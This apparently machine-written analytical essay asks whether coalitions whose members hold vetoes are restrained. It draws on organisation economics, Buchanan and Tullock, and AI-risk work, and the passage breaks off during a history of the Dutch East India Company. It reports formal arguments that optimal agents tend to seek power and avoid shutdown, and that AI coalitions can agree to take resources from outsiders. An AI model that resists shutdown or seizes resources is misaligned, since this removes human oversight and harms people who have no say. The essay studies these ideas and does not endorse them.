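# Shared instrumental goals and the costs that unanimous coalitions impose on outsiders

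## How a veto is supposed to moderate a group

Large organisations can do far more than any one of their members, yet few pursue a single aim to the exclusion of everything else. A car maker seeks profit, but it may keep a loss-making plant open because the union would otherwise strike, or turn down a lucrative contract because its engineers find the work distasteful. A long-standing explanation is that the people inside an organisation want different things and have to reach a compromise before it can act. If so, a group of agents with different goals should be less dangerous than one equally powerful agent with a single goal. Economists have worked on parts of this idea since the mid-twentieth century, and it has since entered debates about artificial intelligence (AI).

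A coalition is a group of agents who act together by a rule they accept while keeping their own goals. Under a unanimity rule, a decision passes only if every member accepts it, so each member has a veto. An outsider is anyone the coalition's decision affects but whose consent is not needed. An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants as a means to other ends. Money and power are the usual instrumental goals. According to the moderation argument, differing goals and the need for agreement keep a coalition from pursuing any one aim to extremes.

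### Firms as coalitions

The MIT economist Robert Gibbons credits two organisation theorists, Richard Cyert and James March, with the view of the firm behind this argument. In *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, Gibbons (2019) quotes their 1963 statement that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They regarded the firm as a coalition without a shared and consistent set of goals, and March described the executive as a political broker. The broker wins support with side payments, which are transfers that secure the consent of members who would otherwise lose. In Cyert and March's account, a side payment may be money, authority, personal treatment or a promise about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who rallies a working majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. Cyert and March had the impression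 that most managers spend much more time managing their coalition than dealing with the outside world.

March asked why organisations are less rational than their members. His colleague Herbert Simon had asked the opposite, how an organisation can manage information and divide up decisions so well that it outperforms the limited people who staff it. Gibbons thinks organisations can be both more and less rational than their members at once, which fits the observation about capability and restraint fairly well. However, the dean needs only a majority, so real firms come closer to the unanimity rule in some decisions than in others. And because Cyert and March studied conflict inside the firm, their account helps explain why a firm lacks a single aim but leaves open how it treats people who don't work there.

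Firms may instead be restrained because they coordinate badly. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, emphasizes that a human observer can often see a better strategy for a corporation's apparent goals than the one it is following, and that nobody knows how to pool many people's strategic skill efficiently. If firms are restrained because their members disagree, a coalition of far more capable agents might be restrained too, but if the cause is poor coordination, the restraint should fade as coordination improves.

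### Pushing toward a goal without maximising it

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, brought several of these ideas into the debate on AI risk. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists the gaps she sees in the standard argument that AI threatens human existence ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The argument is that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, that their goals will probably be bad by human standards, and that they will be able to take control of the future.

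In the strict sense, a goal-directed agent is a utility maximiser, which always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure of outcomes, given its beliefs. For many such measures, control over almost any resource helps raise the score, so maximisers with quite different final goals come into conflict. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could get what they want, since everything could be a red cube, but if either project could fail for lack of energy, the two probably compete for it.

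Grace then points out that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. She calls systems that push toward goals without maximising pseudo-agents. Every physical system is one, because exact maximisation takes too much computation, but they differ in degree. A thermostat is near one end of the range, and a system that took every cost-effective chance to hold a room at 68 degrees, even buying research and building a mining empire, would be near the other. She thinks a useful household robot could be close to the thermostat, with a huge stock of "if this, then that" reflexes and nothing that looks for new ways to keep the house tidy. Buyers may even prefer such machines. If a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal does great damage, customers who can't state their goals exactly have a reason to want something tamer, much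 as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

Grace also runs the standard argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals and seek power, and their goals differ from humanity's, yet few people expect them to end the human race. One could reply that corporations consist of humans who restrain them, or that they are not smart or coherent enough. Grace answers that the original argument then has to state these differences, so that it applies to AI but not to corporations.

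Grace's distinction leaves room for the moderation argument, which needs capable systems that pass up opportunities. Her own argument is not about vetoes, and she does not credit the good behaviour of corporations to divided members. She ends by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. A unanimity rule is one thing that could make capable systems pass up opportunities. The members bound by the rule might be separate AI systems, though whether such systems would form alliances is disputed, or the competing goals within a single system. *Coalitional agency* sketches the second possibility, in which an agent's goals bargain with one another and even the less intelligent parts can keep influence they secured early.

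### A committee that chooses a pizza

A small example, familiar from discussions of AI agency, shows the mechanism precisely. A committee of two people shares a pizza and changes the order only if both accept the change. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. A pair of numbers represents each pizza, with the first person's satisfaction followed by the second's. A plain pizza is (0, 0), pepperoni is (1, 0), mushroom is (0, 1), and a pizza with both toppings is (1, 1). The committee approves a change if neither number falls and at least one rises.

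The committee will swap a plain pizza for one with any topping. It will swap pepperoni for a pizza with both pepperoni and mushroom, but it will never swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. No single ranking of the pizzas, even one that allows ties, reproduces this behaviour. If the committee ranked pepperoni and mushroom equally, it would switch from pepperoni to mushroom once the mushroom pizza also had a few olives, which both members like a little. It still refuses, because the olives don't make up for the first member's lost pepperoni.

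Even so, the committee never trades in a circle, giving something up at each step only to end up where it began. According to a well-known family of results called the coherence arguments, an agent that does not maximise some utility function wastes resources, and Grace lists these arguments among the reasons to expect AI systems to become more strongly goal-directed. The committee has no utility function over pizzas, yet it wastes nothing. More generally, for any consistent pattern of preferences over a finite set of outcomes, with or without gaps but with no cycles, some committee with a unanimity rule and enough members will reproduce the pattern. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the pattern's order dimension, which is one for a complete ranking and two for the pizzas. The result covers choices between outcomes that are certain; gambles are harder to handle.

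The example also shows that the outcome depends on the starting point, since the same two people will keep whichever topping they begin with, pepperoni or mushroom. The default outcome is what happens if the members reach no agreement, and it is the baseline for gains and losses. A change is a Pareto improvement for the members if, compared with the default, it makes at least one of them better off and none worse off. Unless the members have given up their vetoes in advance, a well-informed, self-interested committee should approve only these changes. The definition does not count effects on outsiders, such as whoever bakes or pays for the pizza.

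### Buchanan and Tullock's curve

The best-known formal case for the veto as a protection comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule a rational person would choose for a group before knowing what the group would vote on. An external cost is a loss that a decision causes to people who had no part in making it, such as smoke from a factory that dirties the neighbours' laundry. Buchanan and Tullock argued that an outvoted member bears an external cost too, because he can neither stop the decision nor claim compensation.

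In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* they wrote this as a function:

C<sub>i</sub> = f(N<sub>a</sub>), with N<sub>a</sub> ≤ N

Here N is the size of the group, N<sub>a</sub> is the number of members who must agree before the group acts, and C<sub>i</sub> is the present value of the costs that member i expects other people's actions to impose on him. The curve starts high at N<sub>a</sub> = 1, where any one person may commit the whole group. It falls to zero at N<sub>a</sub> = N, where every member has a veto, because nobody willingly lets others impose a cost that he can prevent.

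Their example is a town that pays for street repairs out of a common tax. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 households split every bill equally, and a repair that costs $1,000 is worth $300 to the household that asks for it. If any household may order repairs, each one will, since its share of its own repair is only $10. Every household then pays $1,000 in total and receives $300 of benefit. Under the unanimity rule, a household would need the consent of 99 neighbours who would each lose $10. Compensating them would take $990, far more than the repair is worth to the household, so the plan fails. A repair worth $1,500 to the household would pass with side payments and leave no neighbour poorer.

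This protection also makes decisions harder to reach. Buchanan and Tullock drew a second curve for the cost of reaching decisions, which climbs steeply as N<sub>a</sub> approaches N. When everyone must consent, each member holds a monopoly over something the others need and can try to claim the whole gain for himself. They thought the bargaining costs in a large group, including the bargains that members fail to reach, might approach infinity. A rational person chooses the rule that minimizes the sum of the two curves, which usually requires less than unanimous consent. The second curve supports the moderation argument, because a group that can hardly agree on anything will seldom do anything drastic.

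The zero at the end of the first curve applies only to members of the group. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter, Buchanan and Tullock apply the rule to many owners who drill into one underground oil pool, where each owner's pumping imposes costs on the others. A majority vote on quotas could still leave a driller with better equipment worse off than he might be, and only a veto removes that risk. The example leaves out the people who buy the oil. In the same chapter's example of a smoking factory chimney, unanimity protects the residents who breathe the smoke because they are parties to the agreement.

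In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock advise extending the group for as long as the spillovers from those left out cost more than the extra bargaining. But their reasoning depends on each person expecting to be sometimes in the winning group and sometimes in the losing one. They warned that it has little relevance to a society with a sharp and lasting division between groups, one of which has a clear advantage from the start. Outsiders are in the position of the disadvantaged group, since they never get a vote.

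### Unanimity of whom?

Hartmut Kliemt, a philosopher and economist at the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, distinguished two meanings of "unanimity" in *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism*, his contribution to the 2015 Liberty Matters online exchange *Anthony de Jasay and the Political Economy of the State*. In the individual sense, any number of people who agree on something may go ahead with it. In the collective sense, the whole body politic must authorise an action, so any one member can block it.

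Kliemt argues that Buchanan and Tullock at least implicitly begin from the collective sense, in which nobody may do anything until all have declined to veto it, so an action that goes ahead leaves no uncompensated victims within the body politic. He thinks this starting point is coherent but mistaken, because it places every act under collective authority before anyone has voted. The political philosopher Anthony de Jasay instead started from the assumption that all acts are allowed at first, and that people deal with the harm they do one another through conventions and agreements.

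The two senses of unanimity have different default outcomes, which determine whom a veto protects. Under collective unanimity, nothing happens by default, and a person who would suffer from a plan can block it. Under individual unanimity, the people who want to act need only each other's consent. Cartels, partnerships and alliances of AI systems work this way. Buchanan and Tullock's curve of external costs falls to zero for their members, but it does not cover outsiders, who may bear costs of any size.

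No single canonical text sets out the moderation argument. Cyert and March contribute the divided organisation, Grace the capable system that does not maximise, and Buchanan and Tullock the veto that brings a member's expected losses to zero, but none of them asserts the combination. The combined argument is roughly that the members of a coalition have different final goals, and pursuing any one goal to an extreme would use up resources that other members want or damage things they value. Because each member can refuse, the plans that pass are compromises every member can live with, and the coalition stays within bounds that an equally strong, single-minded agent would exceed.

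The objection is that a veto restrains a coalition only where its members disagree. The lover of red things and the lover of cubes would both benefit from more energy, so they can agree to take it from someone who has no vote.

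## Which plans a unanimous group blocks and which it approves

Energy is an easy case because both members of that pair can use it. Many other plans would help one member and hurt another, who would veto them. How much a unanimity rule restrains a coalition therefore depends on how often the same plans benefit all its members, which a simple model can quantify.

### Counting the plans that pass

Suppose a coalition of n members considers a plan at random. The plan moves member i away from the default outcome by an amount x<sub>i</sub>, positive for a gain and negative for a loss, and it moves the outsiders by an amount y. Each x<sub>i</sub> follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero, so a member is as likely to lose as to gain. Under the unanimity rule the plan passes if

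x<sub>1</sub> > 0, x<sub>2</sub> > 0, …, x<sub>n</sub> > 0

This condition does not include y, so the group's decision is the same whether the outsiders stand to lose a little or everything they own.

If each member is equally likely to gain or lose from a plan and the members' payoffs are independent, all five members of a group gain 1/32 of the time, or about 3%. If the payoffs always move together, one member's gain guarantees everyone else's, so half of all plans pass. If every pair of members has a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated payoffs and 1 means payoffs that always move together, the chance that everyone gains is 1/6 for five members and 1/(n + 1) for n members.

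To prove this, let z<sub>0</sub>, z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>n</sub> be independent draws from one normal distribution, and let member i's payoff be x<sub>i</sub> = (z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>0</sub>)/√2. Any two members' payoffs have a correlation of 0.5, because both contain z<sub>0</sub>, which supplies half the variance of each. All the payoffs are positive exactly when z<sub>0</sub> is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/(n + 1).

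| Members | Independent payoffs | Correlation 0.5 | Payoffs that move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/11 | 1/2 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/21 | 1/2 |

The moderation argument works very well when payoffs are independent, because each new member halves the chance that a plan passes. With a correlation of 0.5, adding a twentieth member only lowers that chance from 1/20 to 1/21. Payoffs can also be negatively correlated, but the common correlation among n members can't fall below −1/(n − 1). At that limit the payoffs always add up to zero, as they do when members divide a fixed sum, so no plan passes.

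If y is unrelated to the members' payoffs, half of the approved plans hurt outsiders, the same proportion as among all plans. The coalition of five whose payoffs are independent of one another then does a sixteenth of the harm that a single agent would do, but also a sixteenth of the good.

Outsiders do worse if the members' common gain comes from the outsiders' losses. In the model with correlation 0.5, let the outsiders' payoff be z<sub>0</sub>, so that whatever lowers it raises every member's payoff. With five members, a plan passes only if z<sub>0</sub> is the smallest of the six numbers. Outsiders then avoid a loss only if all six are positive, which has a chance of 1/64, so 63 out of 64 approved plans hurt them. The average loss per approved plan is 1.27 standard deviations with five members and 1.59 with ten, because a plan usually needs a larger common gain to benefit all ten. Fewer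 plans pass, though, so the average harm per plan considered falls from 0.28 for a single agent to 0.21 for five members and 0.14 for ten. Requiring five members to agree blocks two thirds of the plans that a single agent would carry out but removes only a quarter of the harm.

A coalition can also search for plans that all its members will approve. If five members with independent payoffs examine 1,000 independent plans, about 31 will pass, and 95 plans are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Ten members have a 62% chance of finding one among 1,000 plans, while twenty would need to examine about a million for a similar chance. A wide search also lets the coalition choose the plan that benefits its members most, again without counting y.

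These figures depend on the assumptions. Real plans are often variants of one idea and share its faults, so a thousand variants may give a group no more chances than a few dozen independent draws. Random changes to an arrangement that already works also tend to make it worse. If the average plan leaves each of five members one standard deviation worse off, and their gains are independent, only one plan in 10,000 benefits all five. A group that searches widely enough will still find such a plan, but examining and debating plans takes time, and Buchanan and Tullock's curve of decision costs applies here too.

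### Side payments

So far, members could only accept or reject a plan. Now suppose they can also compensate one another. A plan changes the positions of five members by +12, +6, +2, −4 and −6, and outsiders lose 30. Without compensation, the last two members would veto it. But the members gain 10 in total, so the winners can compensate the losers. If the first member gives up 10 and the second gives up 4, the fourth can receive 6 and the fifth 8, which leaves every member 2 ahead. All five then vote for the plan, even though outsiders lose 20 more than the members gain.

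With side payments, a plan passes if x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>n</sub> > 0. This sum is normal with mean zero, so it is positive half the time at any correlation, except in the limiting case where it is always zero. For five independent members, side payments raise the share of approved plans from 1/32 to 1/2, the same share a single agent would approve. About 500 of the 1,000 plans then pass.

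In Buchanan and Tullock's town, the need to compensate the neighbours stopped a wasteful street repair because everyone who would pay for it had a vote. In the example of the five members, the people who would bear the loss have no vote. If they had one, the members would have to offer them at least 30 and could offer only 10.

Outsiders might instead pay the coalition to drop the plan. They would pay up to 30, and the members would accept anything above 10. A payment of 15 would stop the plan, but the members would have earned 15 from a plan they never carried out, which gives them a reason to think up more harmful plans. Outsiders who are scattered, uninformed or not yet born can't make such an offer.

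The outsiders' loss can also affect the decision if a member cares about them. Suppose one member feels a fraction *a* of their loss as his own. The members' total gain becomes 10 − 30*a*, and once *a* exceeds one third, no side payments can make the plan acceptable to every member. If all five members care equally, anything above a fifteenth each is enough to block it. A member's concern for outsiders can therefore lead him to veto a plan that harms them, but an indifferent member would have no such reason.

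Side payments require members to have something to pay with and some assurance that the payer will keep his word. Every member can also hold out for a larger share of the surplus, and disputes over shares have broken up many cartels. The figure of one half is therefore an upper limit, and coalitions without money or trust will stay closer to 1/32.

### Trading the veto itself

Members can also bargain over their vetoes before any particular plan comes up. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with vetoes have a reason to do so, and that the group will then behave like a single maximiser. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier argued the opposite, using the example of a committee much like the one that ordered pepperoni or mushroom.

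Their example is again a shared pizza, with David and John scoring five toppings:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Someone occasionally offers to replace John and David's pizza with another. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, yet the two vetoes can leave them stuck with mushroom. Under the contract, they give up these vetoes, so the pair now has one complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

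A simplified version shows why both David and John would sign the contract. Half the time they hold mushroom and are offered anchovy, and the other half they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With vetoes, they refuse every offer, and David's average score is 2 while John's is 1.5. Under the contract, they accept every offer, and the averages rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

The contract's terms must depend on how often each topping is offered. If pepperoni is offered three times as often as anchovy, David's average under the contract falls from 2.5 to 2.25, and he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery, held as soon as both have signed, that decides whether David's promise takes effect. Here the promise should take effect with probability one third. The pair then gets anchovy as often as before, pepperoni replaces mushroom in a quarter of outcomes, and both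 averages rise by 0.25.

This is awkward for the moderation argument, because the members themselves would remove the restraint their disagreement was supposed to provide. Wentworth and Lorell add that a third party could earn a fee by arranging such contracts. They also state several limits. The members in the example accept or refuse each offer without thinking ahead, yet they sign the contract only for its future benefits. If they do think ahead, the value of a topping depends on what they might later trade it for, and it changes with time and new information, so the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking. David and John must also agree about which offers are likely. If they don't, there may be no lottery that suits them both, although they could perhaps bet against each other or sell each other insurance. Bargaining may also break down. Wentworth and Lorell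 present the argument as an intuitive sketch and invite others to make it rigorous.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?*. He had proposed using gaps in an AI system's preferences to keep it willing to be shut down, which would fail if such systems always closed their gaps. He argued that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, the short-sighted veto. Under his alternative, the Caprice Rule, an agent avoids any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every member's scale and better on one, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. A pair that follows this rule and expects an offer of pepperoni will accept anchovy on the way to it, so it avoids waste without needing a complete ranking. A pair that can't see ahead never learns what it missed, so it has no reason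 to sign anything.

Thornley also showed that a commitment doesn't always help. Suppose an agent with no preference between A and B has to pick one. Half the time, picking B would lead to an offer of an improved A, and the other half, picking A would lead to an offer of an improved B. Whichever option the agent commits to in advance, it has a one-half chance of missing an improvement. Wentworth replied that real agents don't know which trades will come up later, and that small examples hide this. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain later offer as a lottery and apply the rule to that. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a set of theorems from a 2023 research programme, also argues that agents with gaps in their preferences need not choose dominated strategies, meaning plans that another available plan beats on every scale.

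Thornley's objection weakens the claim that a coalition must become a single maximiser, but it helps outsiders much less. A coalition that looks ahead will not let a veto over one step block a sequence that leaves every member better off, whether its members sign a contract or follow the Caprice Rule. The Caprice Rule also removes some of the members' own protection, since an arbitrary choice between mushroom and anchovy can leave one of them worse off than the default outcome would.

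### Harsanyi's theorem and the people it covers

If a coalition does come to act as one maximiser, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 limits what it can maximise. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, a set of lecture slides, state it as follows. Every individual, and society as a whole, chooses between risky prospects with known probabilities so as to maximise expected utility. Society also satisfies the ex ante Pareto condition, by which it prefers one prospect to another whenever every individual does, before anyone knows how things will turn out. Society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions:

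W = w<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub>

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* applied this to committees whose members have vetoes. If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the committee. If the committee's completed preferences also fit an expected utility function, that function must be a linear combination of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and even a weight of 1 for John and 0 for David satisfies the formula, so bargaining has to settle how much each member counts.

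The theorem is often used to argue for utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, where "everyone" means everyone in society. For a coalition, the Pareto condition covers only its members, and the sum leaves out everyone else. With equal weights, the plan that gives members 10 and leaves outsiders 30 worse off scores +10, but it would score −20 if the sum included the outsiders. Their loss affects the coalition's score only if it lowers a member's utility.

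The condition that probabilities are known also matters. Pivato and Tchouante report Philippe Mongin's 1995 result that the ex ante Pareto condition and expected utility cannot in general both hold if individuals have different beliefs. One reason is spurious unanimity, in which people agree on a plan because their disagreements happen to cancel out.

A veto protects a member only from losses that she foresees, so even people with identical goals can unanimously approve the wrong act. In an example from Pivato and Tchouante, Ann and Bob think that the world is in state r with probability 0.49, s with 0.02 and t with 0.49. One act pays each of them 100 in r and t and nothing in s, and another pays each of them 100 only in s. Ann privately learns that t is false, and Bob privately learns that r is false. Ann now gives r a probability of 0.96, Bob gives t the same, and both expect the first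 act to pay 96 and the second 4. They vote unanimously for the first act and receive nothing, because their combined information rules out every state but s.

### Why different goals might favour the same means

These results don't establish how strongly the members' payoffs are correlated in practice. When members have different final goals, the main argument for a high correlation is that they need the same means to achieve them.

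Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form, which philosophers call the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

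Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of it for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect reward. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a goal is a reward function that assigns a number to each state. They measure the agent's power at a state s by how well it could do from there on average over many goals:

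POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E averages over the possible goals, and the fraction in front keeps the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent trapped in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

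The theorem relies on a symmetry. Suppose the agent can go left to a few states or right to a larger set that includes a matching state for each one on the left. Any goal that makes going left better has a counterpart, with the rewards of matching states swapped, that makes going right better. So, across all the ways of rearranging a goal's rewards among the states, at least half of those that make one direction better than the other make going right better. The theorem's "most goals" means at least half in this sense. In many environments where someone can shut the agent down, shutdown leads to a single state with no exit while staying on leads to many states, so avoiding shutdown is better for most goals.

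The proof covers agents that act optimally in finite environments they can fully observe. It also counts every rearrangement of a goal equally, although designers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

Several philosophers think the thesis proves less than its supporters need. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's statement, which infers the second from the first. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably seek those things. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human existence depends on a much stronger claim, which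 Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably seek such things to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent has many goals and may refuse to sacrifice all the others to one of them.

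As evidence that machines can weigh several goals, Thorstad describes asking GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, what it would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone alive tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about how a system would act, since a model gives up nothing by giving the right answer in a conversation.

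Scruples are more likely to stop a coalition than a single agent, because one member's refusal is enough to block a plan. If a fifth of all possible members would never agree to disempower others, however large the side payment, a random group of five has only about a one-in-three chance of including none of them. But coalitions usually choose their own members, and they can leave out anyone likely to object.

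J. Dmitri Gallow, another critic, accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes his warning that a careless definition of power makes the thesis empty. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively with no drawbacks, then everyone has a reason to want it. Real power has drawbacks, and whether it is worth having depends on how large they are.

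Tarsney himself finds some truth in the thesis. He asks what an agent with randomly generated final goals would choose if it maximised expected utility. He calls an aim strictly convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it, and absolutely convergent if the agent pursues it with probability 1. An agent's power is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more, and it is certain to choose one that extends its range in every direction. Tarsney's example of the second case is having more of an all-purpose resource such as money, energy or computing power, though he warns that most real choices add some options and remove others.

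He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and face an equal chance of the other nine. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent who is content with everything except a single disaster prefers the first position, because the second leaves a 1/12 chance of the disaster. An agent who values only one outcome prefers the second, because the first would give that outcome only a 1/9 chance. Two such members of a coalition could both want power and still veto each other's choice of which kind of power to seek.

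### From most goals to every member

The claim that most goals favour power describes one agent with one goal, but a unanimity rule requires every member to agree. If a proportion p of goals favours a plan and the members' goals are independent draws, all n members favour it with probability p<sup>n</sup>. If two thirds of goals favour power, five members all favour it with probability (2/3)<sup>5</sup> = 32/243, or about 13%. If only just over half of goals favour it, the probability is about 3%. Five members are more likely than not to agree on it only if p exceeds about 87%.

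Turner and colleagues note a related problem in a footnote. If B is better than A for most goals, and C is better than B for most goals, the two majorities need not consist of the same goals. Each of two steps toward power can therefore serve most of a coalition's goals even though few of those goals are served by both.

Later results have raised p in some cases. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the lower bound in one of the original examples, where the agent should avoid a dead end, from half of the rearrangements of each goal to three quarters. The chance that five members all agree would then be at least about 24%. The paper suggests that the proportion may be far higher in richer environments, and that perhaps only one in a million goals would make it best for the player in the video game Pac-Man to die immediately. With p that close to 1,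 five members would agree on survival almost every time. On this arithmetic, unanimity is much more likely about survival than about conquest, where members have to weigh drawbacks and scruples against the gains.

The assumption of independent draws probably makes the moderation argument look stronger than it is. People usually form partnerships because they already want some of the same things, and agents with a similar upbringing or training are likely to have similar goals.

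Side payments close much of the remaining gap if the gains can be divided. The 13% figure applies when each member must accept or reject the plan as it stands. If a plan for gaining power is worth +1 to each member whose goals favour it and −1 to each of the others, then with side payments it passes when at least three of the five are in favour, which happens 79% of the time. If opponents lose almost nothing, a single supporter can compensate them all, and the plan passes in 99.6% of cases.

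Money makes agreement easy because members don't need to approve of how the others will spend it. Someone who wants to build cathedrals and someone who wants to save whales can rob a third party together and split the proceeds, much as shareholders with different tastes can agree to pursue profit. Energy, land and computing power are also easy to divide, though Tarsney notes that treating such resources as useful for any goal is an idealisation. An agent that only wants one cup of coffee has little use for a fifth of a power station unless it can sell its share.

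### Power over one another

Power over the other members is different because members may have to compete for it, though Tarsney observes that they don't always. If friends ordering pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the order. But if they want different toppings and won't defer, one person can be sure of getting her way only if the others can't stop her. The payoffs of a plan that only shifts control from one member to another add up to zero, and neither side payments nor a wider search will produce a version that everyone accepts.

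This does give the moderation argument some support. Tarsney thinks that absolute power, or something close to it, would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility. He also thinks that in a world of many powerful agents, the convergence thesis may be little help in predicting how they behave. Members who can't share absolute power have a reason to veto any plan that might give it to one of them. They may even refuse a plan that makes them richer. Suppose two members hold 10 units each and a plan brings in 10 more, split 9 to 1. The second member gains 1, but his share of their joint holdings drops from a half to 11/30, so he might do well to refuse if he expects a later dispute with his partner.

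An equal split removes his objection, since both would then hold 15. Members can also gain relative power together if it comes from outsiders. Suppose the two members hold 10 each, the outsiders hold 20, and the plan transfers 10 from the outsiders to the members in equal parts. Each member's share of the total rises from 25% to 37.5%, while the outsiders' share falls from 50% to 25%. Rivalry between the members limits how they can divide the gain, and it can stop a plan if they don't trust each other to keep to the division, but it gives neither of them a reason to spare the outsiders.

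## The Dutch East India Company and the Banda Islands

Around 1600, merchants from rival Dutch cities were bidding against each other for the same Asian spices. By joining forces they could all gain, partly at the expense of people in Asia who would have no say. In 1602 they formed the Dutch East India Company, which historians usually call the VOC, after its Dutch initials. Its founders distrusted one another and carefully divided control of the company. In 1621 its soldiers destroyed the society of the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia.

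### From rival voyages to a monopoly

The first Dutch fleet to sail to Asia and back returned to Amsterdam in 1597. *Shareholder Activism at the Dutch East India Company 1622* (de Jongh, 2010) reports that only 87 of its 240 men survived and that the cargo barely covered the costs. But the voyage had opened the route, and firms in other cities soon sent their own ships. One expedition that returned in 1599 made a 399% profit. Each firm raised money for a single voyage and paid its investors when the ships returned. Together the firms raised the price of spices in Asia and lowered it in the Netherlands.

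The merchants understood the problem but could not solve it themselves. The Amsterdam firms merged in 1600, but merchants in Zeeland, a province to the south-west, refused to join them because they feared Amsterdam would dominate a united company. The historian F. S. Gaastra describes in the Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie* how the government then forced a merger. The Dutch Republic was at war with the king of Spain, who also ruled Portugal, and its leaders wanted a company strong enough to fight him in Asia.

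The States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, granted the company its charter on 20 March 1602. For 21 years nobody else was allowed to sail from the Netherlands east of the Cape of Good Hope or through the Straits of Magellan. The charter also let the company make treaties with Asian rulers, build forts, keep soldiers and appoint governors and judges (Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). *An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010) compares the company to the local boards that ran the Dutch navy. The company's directors answered both to investors and to the States General, and the States General soon had more influence over them.

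### Seventeen directors and a majority vote

The old firms became six regional branches, called chambers. The charter fixed each chamber's part of the company's operations, and each chamber sent directors to a central board of seventeen, the Heren XVII ("Gentlemen Seventeen"). The shares of capital below are calculated from the subscriptions de Jongh reports.

| Chamber | Share of operations | Share of capital raised | Seats on the board |
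|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1/2 | 57.3% | 8 |
| Zeeland | 1/4 | 20.2% | 4 |
| Delft, Rotterdam, Hoorn, Enkhuizen | 1/16 each | 22.5% together | 1 each |
| Any chamber except Amsterdam, in turn | | | 1 |

Amsterdam's investors supplied more than half the money, but its directors held only eight of the seventeen seats. Zeeland's negotiators had wanted one vote per chamber, which would have cut Amsterdam's share of the vote to a sixth. They accepted one vote per director after winning the fixed share of operations and a rule that the board would meet in Zeeland for two years out of every eight.

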